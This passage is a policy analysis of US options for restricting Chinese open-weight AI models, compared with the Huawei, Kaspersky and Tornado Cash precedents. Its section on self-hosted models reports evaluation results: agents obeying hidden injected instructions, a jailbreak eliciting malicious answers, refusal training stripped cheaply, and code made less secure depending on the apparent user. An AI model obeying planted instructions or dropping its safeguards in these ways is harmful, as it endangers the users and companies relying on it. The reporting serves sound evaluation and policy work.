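A listing could still discourage some American companies. A host that works with Moonshot AI to make K3 run well might send it unpublished technical information, which could count as an export and need a licence. Lawyers at a large company might also advise against any connection with a listed firm, even where the law permits it. If Axios' "effectively" refers to this over-compliance, it may prove correct for some big companies, but Zhipu has American users, so not every company over-complies. A listing would mainly affect the developer, which would lose lawful access to American chips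 and tools. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Sanctions would restrict Americans more tightly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency and prohibit dealings with foreign persons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would make the government identify offenders and consider both adding them to the Entity List and imposing emergency sanctions.

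If Moonshot AI came under sanctions, an American company could no longer pay for its API or sign its hosting agreement. DoorDash says it pays no Chinese developer, so it would have no payments to stop. It might also be able to keep downloading new models for free because of an exemption in the sanctions law.

### Whether the government may forbid a download

IEEPA does not let the president block the import or export of "information or informational materials". Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whose argument Interconnected summarises, thinks a court could treat the download of an open model as an exempt transfer of information. A court could instead treat it as a service, which the president can restrict. The exemption also matters for the ICTS rules because they rest on the same emergency powers.

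The exemption looks strongest for a researcher who downloads a finished file and runs it alone, and weakest for a customer of Moonshot AI's API, who buys a continuing service from a Chinese company. An American host that downloads a free Qwen model once and then sells access to it is harder to classify. The download might be exempt, but selling access is a domestic service that the government may have more power to regulate. No court has decided whether model weights qualify as informational materials.

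Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it would have applied to a student who downloads DeepSeek as well as a cloud company that hosts it. The bill would not have constrained foreigners, and in practice it would not have constrained most private downloaders either, because the police would rarely detect them.

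A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Open Source For You, warns that a ban on freely available weights "could enter into First Amendment speech issues". Sharma, a law professor, doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. The argument for protection is that weights are information people publish and study, and a ban would stop Americans from receiving it. On the other side, people don't read weights for a message, and the government could say that it is regulating what the file does when it runs. Courts have faced a similar dispute over encryption software. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

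A ban on hosting is probably easier to defend than a ban on possession, because it regulates a commercial service and leaves people free to obtain the model file. Government purchasing rules are even easier to defend, because the government can decline to buy a product without forbidding anyone else to use it. This helps to explain why Congress has gone no further than purchasing rules.

### Warnings and forced disclosure

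Officials can also discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. The security agencies' September advisory on distillation was one public warning. *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists other proposals, including warning letters from financial regulators and appearances before hostile congressional committees. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

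A letter of this kind is not legally binding, but a bank that receives one from its regulator will take it seriously because the same regulator supervises the rest of its business. A twelve-person start-up with no regulator can ignore it. One of Axios' sources described pressure through purchasing rules, threats of listing and public campaigns as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

The plan that Reuters reported in November would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, three people said, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. The plan would leave every use legal, but it aimed to make companies reluctant to be seen using the models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

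Such a rule would affect a consumer brand like Airbnb much more than a firm whose customers care only about price. It also depends on companies knowing which models they use. Before the independent developer's discovery, a company that bought Cursor could not have disclosed that it relied on a Moonshot AI model, because it could not have known. The House report's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help if every supplier kept one. Moonshot AI's licence already requires the largest products built on K3 to display the model's name, which is stricter than anything American law requires of them.

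Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, welcomed the plan. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that labels would be "meaningless without the context provided by robust public evaluations". A customer who learns that a chatbot uses Qwen still doesn't know whether that makes it dangerous, and people who see warning labels on harmless products could start ignoring all such labels.

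### The House committees' case against company use

When they opened their inquiry in April, the chairmen of the two House committees argued that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In the main findings of their November report, they accuse none of the three companies of breaking a law. They present the companies as examples of how a foreign technology becomes hard to remove.

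In the committees' scenario, a company adopts a Chinese model because it is cheap and works well, adapts it, connects it to other software and sells the result to customers who may never learn the model's origin. After a few years, the developer changes its terms or Beijing withholds the next version, and by then switching to another model is expensive. The committees cite licences that already require some large users to negotiate, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They compare the risk to that of Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after official warnings and which Congress later paid billions to remove. They argue that a renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast.

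Companies may not bear all of this risk. If a coding tool writes insecure software, its customers and their customers suffer too. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) cites Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies as saying that companies will always ignore security to get a lower upfront cost. This is a serious argument for a rule, because a manager who saves money today may bear little of the harm if something goes wrong.

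The committees' own evidence that companies depend on Chinese models is mixed. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Sharma also worries about dependence but calls it "shallow" today. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops publishing, so a company would lose only later versions. A ban would impose some of that loss immediately. Supporters can reply that switching gets harder over time, so a small loss now prevents a larger one later, but this is true only for companies that would have become more dependent.

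American companies that gave up Chinese models could switch to American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, and many could pay for a closed model instead. But the report found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, so the committees put an American open-weight programme first among their recommendations. They also want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. None of the recommendations that Bot Mutiny, IANS or Smalley describe would prohibit Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests.

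### Flaws and slant in self-hosted models

The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Moolenaar told Reuters that other risks remain, and tests support this claim.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department institute that helped to test K3, had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes the results of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. In one part of the evaluation, testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents running the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents running the American reference models. Instructions hidden in a customer's email could, for example, make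 a company's support assistant send out someone else's records.

A company can't tell from the ratio alone how often this would happen. If an American model followed 1 hidden instruction in 1,000, the DeepSeek model would follow 12, and a company might manage that risk by limiting what the assistant can do. If the American model followed 5 in 100, the DeepSeek model would follow 60, and few companies would want to deploy it. The results apply only to the versions that CAISI tested.

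CAISI also tested the models with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters much more if fraudsters use the model than if an insurance company uses it to sort claims.

Two studies found that Chinese models can write less secure code depending on the subject of the prompt or who the user appears to be. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that when the security firm CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks that mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rose by as much as half. An increase of half would be from 20 flawed programs in 100 to 30, for example. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work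 for the US government, but said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might accidentally damage its work on them, though customers would get the same bad code whether the flaws were accidental or deliberate.

A self-hosted model also keeps its political slant. Some Chinese models deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact. CAISI found that this slant grew stronger with each new Chinese model, in English, Mandarin and other languages. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. This matters much more to a news company than to a food delivery company sorting menus. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" its Qwen model to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality.

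Companies do face these risks, so restricting their use of Chinese models could reduce the harm, but how much depends on what they use instead. CAISI compared DeepSeek with American reference models, but a company that gives up Qwen may choose another small open model to save money, and that model may have its own weaknesses. A fair test would compare the model a company uses with the one it would switch to, on the same task and after the same retraining.

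### The case that companies are the wrong target

In a statement on 27 July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Writing for Anthropic, he says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that American companies' use of Chinese models does not affect that risk, and that the most dangerous model might never be published and could instead go straight to the Chinese army and security services.

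His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their users didn't intend. Amodei writes that a ban on business use would do nothing about this because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The House report contains evidence for his point about misuse. According to Bot Mutiny, testers reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, which a criminal could afford.

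The argument is weaker for alignment. An honest company can run a badly aligned agent that deletes the company's files or attacks another company's network, and a ban that moved the company to a safer model would reduce that risk. The statement also doesn't answer the committees' concerns about dependence or insecure code, which can harm the public even when the firms involved obey the law.

Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and its Fable costs more than three times as much as K3. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. Since a ban would probably bring Anthropic customers, his opposition to it deserves some credit. But he also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would weaken the same competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* describes his position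 as an indirect way of eliminating them. Chip controls could also serve the security purpose he gives for them, so the commercial benefit doesn't settle whether he is right.

Other technology companies put more weight on cost and competition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a letter on 24 July that asked the government to preserve access to open-weight models. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent their own letter on 22 July, which called the loss of foreign models "a tax on intelligence" that their competitors abroad would not have to pay. Under a ban, a start-up in Boston would pay for a more expensive model, while a rival in Berlin could keep using K3 and remain a Moonshot AI customer.

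The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. The larger companies' letter also suggested that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, because more people can study the models and build defences. Amodei disagrees. He argues that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might need only widely available materials, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. An open model helped the defenders in the Hugging Face break-in, which supports the letter's argument for cybersecurity but is little evidence about biology.

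The House chairmen worry mostly about harm that enters through ordinary companies, while Amodei worries mostly about armies, spies and criminals. Much of the dispute comes from this difference, and both could be right. They also agree that the government should test the models and act against distillation. They mainly disagree about whether dependence and hidden flaws are serious enough to justify taking useful tools away from firms that have done nothing wrong.

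### Testing first and then restricting hosts

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a middle course. CAISI would test Chinese models quickly and publish the results. The government would then work with American developers on standards for measurable faults, such as backdoors, obedience to hidden instructions and political slant. Cloud companies and large customers could adopt the standards voluntarily. Finally, the Commerce Department could use the test results to write an ICTS rule restricting particular models, developers or uses. A well-equipped testing institute would cost $60 million a year, according to the article.

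Hosts would have to do more than they do now. Microsoft announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, and no other major provider has publicly claimed to have done this for any Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the safety assessment to the customer. A small company that rents such a model is unlikely to have a team that can look for backdoors.

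Published results would give a host a reason to remove one model and keep another, and would make a restriction easier to defend in court. They could also allow restrictions to vary by use. A model that obeys hidden instructions might be acceptable for summarising menus on an isolated machine but not for an agent with access to customer records. But according to the article, no Chinese model would come close to passing on present evidence. If that proved right, the result would still be a ban on hosting Chinese models, though one supported by better evidence.

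*Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes giving Chinese and American models the same tests and allowing only those that pass into the US market. That addresses the complaint of protectionism, and it would catch dangerous American open models too. Amodei also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, and says they would have to be global to be effective, which requires China's cooperation.

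Speed would be a problem in any of these schemes. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. CAISI and its British counterpart published a first assessment of K3 in days. Even an assessment that quick would come too late to stop the earliest downloads if a developer released a model's weights without warning.

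## Companies: removing Huawei equipment and Kaspersky software

If a country bans Chinese models after companies have built products on them, those companies will have to remove the models. The United States has recently ordered two similar removals. The removal of network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE began years ago and is less than half finished, by the latest official count. Removing antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky took a little over three months from announcement to cut-off, largely because the seller did most of the work.

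### From a warning to a duty to remove

In 2012, the House intelligence committee described the threats that Huawei's access to American telecommunications could create (Mulligan and Linebaugh, *Huawei and U.S. Law*, 2021). Its report was not binding, and the House Homeland Security Committee says small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and it worked. The think tank CSIS estimates in *With U.S. Restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, Where Will Rural America Turn?* that about a quarter of the networks in the Rural Wireless Association used some of it in 2018. The association's 55 members each had fewer than 100,000 subscribers.

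In November 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred carriers from spending money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service in remote areas, on new equipment from companies it considered a security threat (FCC, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, 2020). Carriers could leave their existing radios on the towers. Congress went further in March 2020 with the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. The rules that followed required carriers eligible for the subsidies to remove and replace the equipment (Braverman, Browne and Mark, *Let Her Rip! FCC Adopts Remove-and-Replace Rules*, 2021), and a carrier that depends on the subsidies can hardly refuse.

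The government was slow to close some gaps. The FCC moved to extend its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models only in June 2026, as Deng (2026) reports in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*.

### What the replacement has cost, and how much is finished

In 2020, the FCC asked carriers what it would cost to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Fifty-two filed estimates, according to TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020), and about $1.62 billion of their total looked eligible for reimbursement. Nextgov's *FCC Estimates Replacing Chinese Telecom Equipment Will Cost at Least $1.6 Billion* (2020) noted that the figure could rise because it covered only carriers that had filed voluntarily. Within two years, the approved costs were 2.7 times the first estimate.

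| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $1.84 billion | Costs reported by the first 52 carriers |
| December 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money voted by Congress |
| 2022 | $4.98 billion | Costs approved in carriers' applications |
| December 2024 | $3.08 billion | Further borrowing authorised by Congress |
| May 2026 | $1.49 billion | Claims approved for payment |

The first funding vote fell so far short that the FCC could give carriers only 39.5% of their approved amounts. A carrier approved for $10 million got $3.95 million, which might replace the radios on some of its towers while its customers still relied on the old ones on the others. The remaining money arrived in spring 2025, and most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

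Most carriers missed the deadline. In mid-June, they had certified 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Progress since December 2025 seems to have been slower than Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) suggests. It compares the 53 with 13 in December, but the 13 seem to be participants that had started the programme's closing paperwork, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* describes them. By June, carriers had started that paperwork for only 22 projects.

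Carriers gave mostly physical reasons for the delays. In the status updates of spring 2026, 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Labour shortages and weather each affected about 15%, and permits or access to sites about 11%. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that Bristol Bay, a carrier in Alaska, could not reach some sites during the winter and spring, and that another carrier had a migratory bird's nest on a tower. A third, Eltopia, blamed late reimbursement from the FCC for holding up a shipment of new equipment. The FCC was still granting extensions in September, according to *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026).

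The public has paid for most of the removal of Huawei equipment. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports that the FCC repaid the $3.08 billion loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction in June 2026. Carriers with two million customers or fewer can now recover all of their approved costs. Level 3 Communications, which was outside that group, got 29.79%. If a ban on models came without such a fund, the companies that had chosen those models would pay the whole bill.

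The FCC has had trouble confirming that equipment is gone, even though inspectors can see and count it. It proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for keeping inspectors out of two premises. A Utah provider paid $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. These sums are small, but the FCC can also demand all its money back and bar a carrier from other subsidies.

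The security risk has presumably fallen in the networks that finished removing the equipment, and fallen less elsewhere. The programme did not involve searching every private network. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that a House investigation found gaps in the wider effort in August 2026.

### Section 889 and the price of a declaration

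Congress used Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 to press government contractors to stop using equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese makers of radios and surveillance cameras (Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua). Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying the equipment. Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of a system, even if only in work for other customers.

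Part B therefore goes much further than the clause that applies the DeepSeek order to contractors, which covers only their federal work. Under Part B, a company that cleans one federal building may have to replace the Hikvision cameras in its own warehouse in another state. Its subcontractors can keep theirs, because Part B applies only to the company that signs the federal contract.

The government published an estimate of what Part B would cost in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020). It expected businesses to spend at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. Its own costs would be $11 billion and then $2.2 billion. These are enormous sums, and nearly all of the first one comes from a single form. Officials assumed that 102,792 contractors would each declare 378 times a year whether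 they used the equipment, and that each declaration would take three hours of a manager's time at $94.76 an hour:

102,792 × 378 × 3 × $94.76 ≈ $11 billion.

The agencies were already planning to let companies declare once a year instead. Counting one declaration per company each year rather than 378 reduces the estimated cost to about $29 million, though a company that answered yes would still have to declare with every offer.

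The estimate also leaves out the costs that matter most for a ban on models, because officials had no reliable data on what companies would spend to look for the equipment or to remove and replace it. The $12 billion is probably far too high as a forecast of paperwork costs, and it doesn't include the cost of removal.

Until August 2022, the head of an agency could give a contractor more time by waiving Part B for a particular contract. To request a waiver, the contractor first had to search its supply chain and submit a full account of the equipment there and a plan for phasing it out.

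### How the Kaspersky decision worked

The Commerce Department's decision against Kaspersky was its first final prohibition under the ICTS rules, which officials have also considered using against Chinese models. The process began with a Justice Department request in August 2021, and the decision was signed in June 2024, after subpoenas, meetings and a written defence from the company.

The department gave three main reasons for prohibiting Kaspersky software in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). Kaspersky is subject to Russian law and must cooperate with Russia's security service, which the company did not dispute. Its software runs at the core of the operating system, as antivirus programs need to, so its engineers could reach almost anything on a customer's computer. They could also use that access to install malicious software or withhold protective updates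 from a chosen customer. The department did not think it needed evidence on how well the product caught viruses, because its concern was how Russia could use it. Kaspersky offered technical safeguards and changes to its American operations, but the department judged them insufficient.

The prohibition took effect in two stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the covered products. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its Security Network, which collects data about suspicious files from their machines. From that date, no one in the United States could legally resell the software or build it into another product, including products sold under another company's name. Purely informational services, such as training and threat reports, stayed legal.

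People who already had Kaspersky software could keep using it without legal penalties, but they would bear the security risks themselves, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). In Becker's formula, the penalty *f* for users was zero, so the threat of punishment gave them no reason to stop.

The department could rely on Kaspersky's antivirus software losing its value once updates stopped. Antivirus software recognises much of what it blocks from descriptions of known malware, and criminals write new malware all the time. A copy last updated on 28 September would still catch old viruses in December, but would miss more and more new ones. Users would soon be better off switching to a competitor, even if they did not care about Russia.

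Most users did not have to choose a replacement. The Hacker News (2024) reports that Kaspersky agreed with Pango Group, an American company, to move its US customers to Pango's antivirus product, UltraAV. On 19 September, according to SecurityWeek, customers found that a Kaspersky update had replaced the company's own program with UltraAV. SC World's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* puts the number of machines at nearly one million. Some customers were furious that nobody had asked them. The episode also demonstrated the power that worried the Commerce Department, since a company controlled from Moscow had remotely changed the security software on American computers.

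### Whether downloaded weights decay

Moonshot AI has no such power over a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, which will do the same tasks equally well in 2028. Weights do become outdated in other ways. A model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, so an old coding model may recommend a library that programmers have since abandoned. The software that runs models also changes, and a company that keeps an old version to support an old model may miss security fixes. But the company can deal with much of this without the developer, by giving the model current documents or training it further, whereas a Kaspersky customer could not realistically compile its own daily list of new viruses.

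The model also falls behind newer ones. This puts slower and less certain pressure on a company to replace it than the loss of antivirus updates does, because a model far from the best available can still be good enough to sort restaurant menus. A company that uses the model for cyber defence would need to replace it sooner, since attackers will be using newer ones.

A Kaspersky-style decision against Moonshot AI would therefore cut off its API customers on the day it took effect, but a company running its own copy could continue for years. Ending Kaspersky's updates and data collection removed some of the risk even on machines whose owners kept the software, because it closed the channels through which Russia could have used it. A self-hosted model has no such channels, and any backdoor is already in the file, so the government could remove that risk only by making the user stop running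 the model.

### Why compliance weighs more on small firms

Small companies have to read the same rules as large ones, even when their contracts are short. The government's estimates for Section 889 assume that a company of any size needs 20 hours to understand the declaration, eight to understand the contract clause and four for training. Those 32 hours cost about $3,000, which is 1.5% of annual revenue for a consultant with revenue of $200,000 and 0.0015% for a company with revenue of $200 million. About 74% of the vendors registered to sell to the government were small.

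*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measures how firms responded to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It uses seven years of records from a global cloud company and compares the change among EU firms with the change among similar American firms, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally, such as cheaper storage. EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to the American firms. The gap opened gradually and was still growing seven quarters after the law took effect, according to a chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*.

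Demirer and colleagues estimate that the firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data was a small part of their spending. The effect of losing an AI model would also depend on its share of a company's spending. Suppose a company spends 1% of its budget on Kimi K3 and has to move to Anthropic's Fable, which costs $50 per million output tokens instead of $15. If it uses the same number of tokens, its total costs rise by 2.3%. For a start-up that spends 30% of its budget on Kimi K3, the same move raises total costs by 70%. The first company could absorb the increase or look for a cheaper model than Fable, but the start-up would have to look for a cheaper one.

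The evidence on company size is less precise. Surveys estimated that GDPR compliance costs $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones, according to ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*. For a smaller firm with revenue of $50 million and a larger one with $20 billion, that would be 3.4% and 0.35% of revenue. An early working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), estimated that profits fell by 8% on average, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. Later work found that profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms, with no loss of sales. The size of the loss is uncertain, but smaller companies bore most of the burden in both estimates.

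Some of these costs recur every year. Decarolis and Firullo, in a review published by the law firm Clifford Chance, single out legal interpretation, documentation and monitoring. The firm has a financial interest in the subject, but a company subject to a model ban would need all three because developers publish new models and derivatives every week.

### What replacing a banned model would involve

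Suppose an insurance company with 400 employees has to give up Qwen and everything made from it. The company has trained one Qwen model to summarise claims and uses another to search its documents. It also buys a coding tool from a vendor, and its data scientists keep various models on their laptops.

The company first has to find all of this. Invoices will show the coding tool but not the free downloads, so someone must search servers, laptops and backups for weights, and the company's programs for calls to a model. A renamed derivative often comes with a settings file that describes its design. A design that matches Qwen's is a clue, but another developer could have copied the published design and trained new weights. If the company has the model's weights, it can compare them with the original's, because light further training usually changes them little. This comparison won't detect distillation.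 The company has no files to examine for the coding tool, so it has to ask the vendor, who may not know either.

Next, the company needs a substitute that works. To test one, it could have both models summarise 500 old claims and ask experienced staff to mark the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. Average quality isn't enough, because a new model could write better summaries of 490 claims but leave out a crucial exclusion in the other ten.

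The company then has to rebuild its system around the new model. It can reuse its training examples if it kept them, but it has to repeat the training, because adjustments fitted to Qwen's weights don't work on another model's. It also has to process its whole document archive again. The search model turns every document into a list of numbers and finds similar lists, but lists from two different models are not comparable. Staff must also rewrite instructions that they had tuned to Qwen.

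After running both systems side by side, the company switches over and deletes the old model, including copies in backups and on laptops. If the ban extends to models trained on Qwen's outputs, the company must also check whether it used Qwen to write any training data. It has to keep checking for banned models after the switch, since the coding vendor could change models later.

Much of the work of replacing a model is easier than replacing radios. The insurer can download a new model in hours, without the delays that snow and nesting birds cause for work on towers. It can usually run the new model on the same accelerators, whereas a carrier has to buy new equipment and send people up towers to install it. If the new model fails, the company can go back to the old one the same day, at least until the legal deadline. Even the six months that DoorDash allowed for its hardest replacement is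 much shorter than the carriers' delays.

An open-weight model is harder to find than Huawei equipment. A carrier knows where its towers are, and its radios can't be copied or renamed the way model files can. Testing a replacement is also harder, because a new radio that follows the same technical standards should carry the same calls, while a new model will give different answers. Proving removal may be the hardest part. The Utah provider could not account for even physical equipment, and no inspector could be sure that an employee hadn't kept a copy of a model on a disk at home.

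The search also raises the cost per use more for small companies. Suppose it costs $150,000, including legal advice, whatever the company's size, and replacing each use of a model costs another $40,000 (both numbers are invented). A company with 25 uses pays $1.15 million, or $46,000 per use. A company with two uses pays $230,000, or $115,000 per use. The smaller company may decide to skip the search, drop every open model whose origin it can't easily establish, and buy access to a closed American one. If it had been running Qwen on its own machines, it would then start sending its customers' data to an American company's servers.

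## Hosts: the US sanctions on the Tornado Cash software

A government that cannot search every private disk may try to restrict models through hosts instead, since most people get their models from a few download sites and cloud companies. The US Treasury tried something similar in August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a public program that hides the path of cryptocurrency payments. No company could switch it off, so the sanctions depended on other people refusing to deal with it. Many did, and weekly use fell by about 72%. But the program kept running, and the North Korean hackers whom the Treasury wanted to stop could still use it.

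### How the software hides a payment

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together). The ledger shows the sending address, receiving address and amount of every payment. It doesn't name the owners of addresses, but anyone who learns who owns an address can look up everything it has sent or received.

To break this trail, a user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits of the same size. The user's computer calculates a code from a secret number and sends the code with the deposit. Later, the user withdraws the same amount to a new address by submitting a mathematical proof that they know the secret number behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025)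 explains that the amounts have to be fixed so that nobody can match a withdrawal to a deposit by its size. A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, so a middleman called a relayer can submit the withdrawal and keep a small part of the money.

The software protects its users only if there are many of them. If 1,000 people have each put 1 ether into a pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal, but if only one person has, the observer knows who it was.

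The Tornado Cash pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when anyone sends them a request. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or remove the contracts, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals judge Willett (2024) describes the ceremony and some people who had lawful reasons to use the pools. Tyler Almeida wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift. Kevin Vitale had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his home address.

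The Treasury aimed the sanctions at money launderers. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), people had laundered more than $7 billion through the software since 2019, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, had stolen. On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the website and 37 smart contracts to its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to make any transaction with them.

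### Who refused to deal with it

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers publish code, removed the Tornado Cash source code and suspended its main developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his classes, posted a copy so that others could still study it. Five weeks after the sanctions, OFAC said Americans were free to copy, publish and teach the code. GitHub then restored it in a form that people could read but not edit, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. EFF (2023), a digital-rights group that represented Green, points out that even a company as large and well advised as Microsoft had thought it necessary to remove everything. GitHub clearly over-complied, and the removal had no effect on the pools, which ran from the copy on the blockchain. OFAC's guidance left some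 doubt because it did not cover reusing the code in a new program.

Some of the pools held USDC, a one-dollar token issued by the American company Circle. Circle can freeze USDC at any address, and it froze the tokens in the sanctioned pools. Other pools held ether, which no company could freeze because it has no issuer.

The Tornado Cash website, which let people use the pools without technical knowledge, went offline. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the makers of major wallets, the apps in which people manage cryptocurrency, blocked access to the software or displayed warnings. Companies that run Ethereum computers for these apps refused to pass on requests to the pools. People who ran their own Ethereum computers could still use the pools. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023), the founders had already added a sanctions check to the website in April 2022, after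 the Lazarus Group began sending stolen money through the pools, although they knew the check would be easy to evade.

Someone still has to add each request to the ledger. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that Ethermine, the company that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions before the sanctions, stopped processing them once the Treasury announced the sanctions. In September 2022, Ethereum changed how transactions are added to the ledger. Since then, specialised companies called builders have assembled most transactions into blocks, and participants called proposers have chosen which block to add.

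In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) tracked the 12 builders that made about 79% of Ethereum's blocks. Several large builders handled Tornado Cash transactions, but most of them stopped when a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023. After that, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that these 12 still accepted. Titan had made about 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February 2023. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user who needed Titan would wait about two minutes on average.

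The report's estimates show how much one willing company can undo. Excluding Titan and one other builder, the share of blocks that included a Tornado Cash transaction fell roughly two thirds below its earlier trend after the ruling. Including them, it fell only about an eighth below trend, and the statistical evidence for even that drop is weak.

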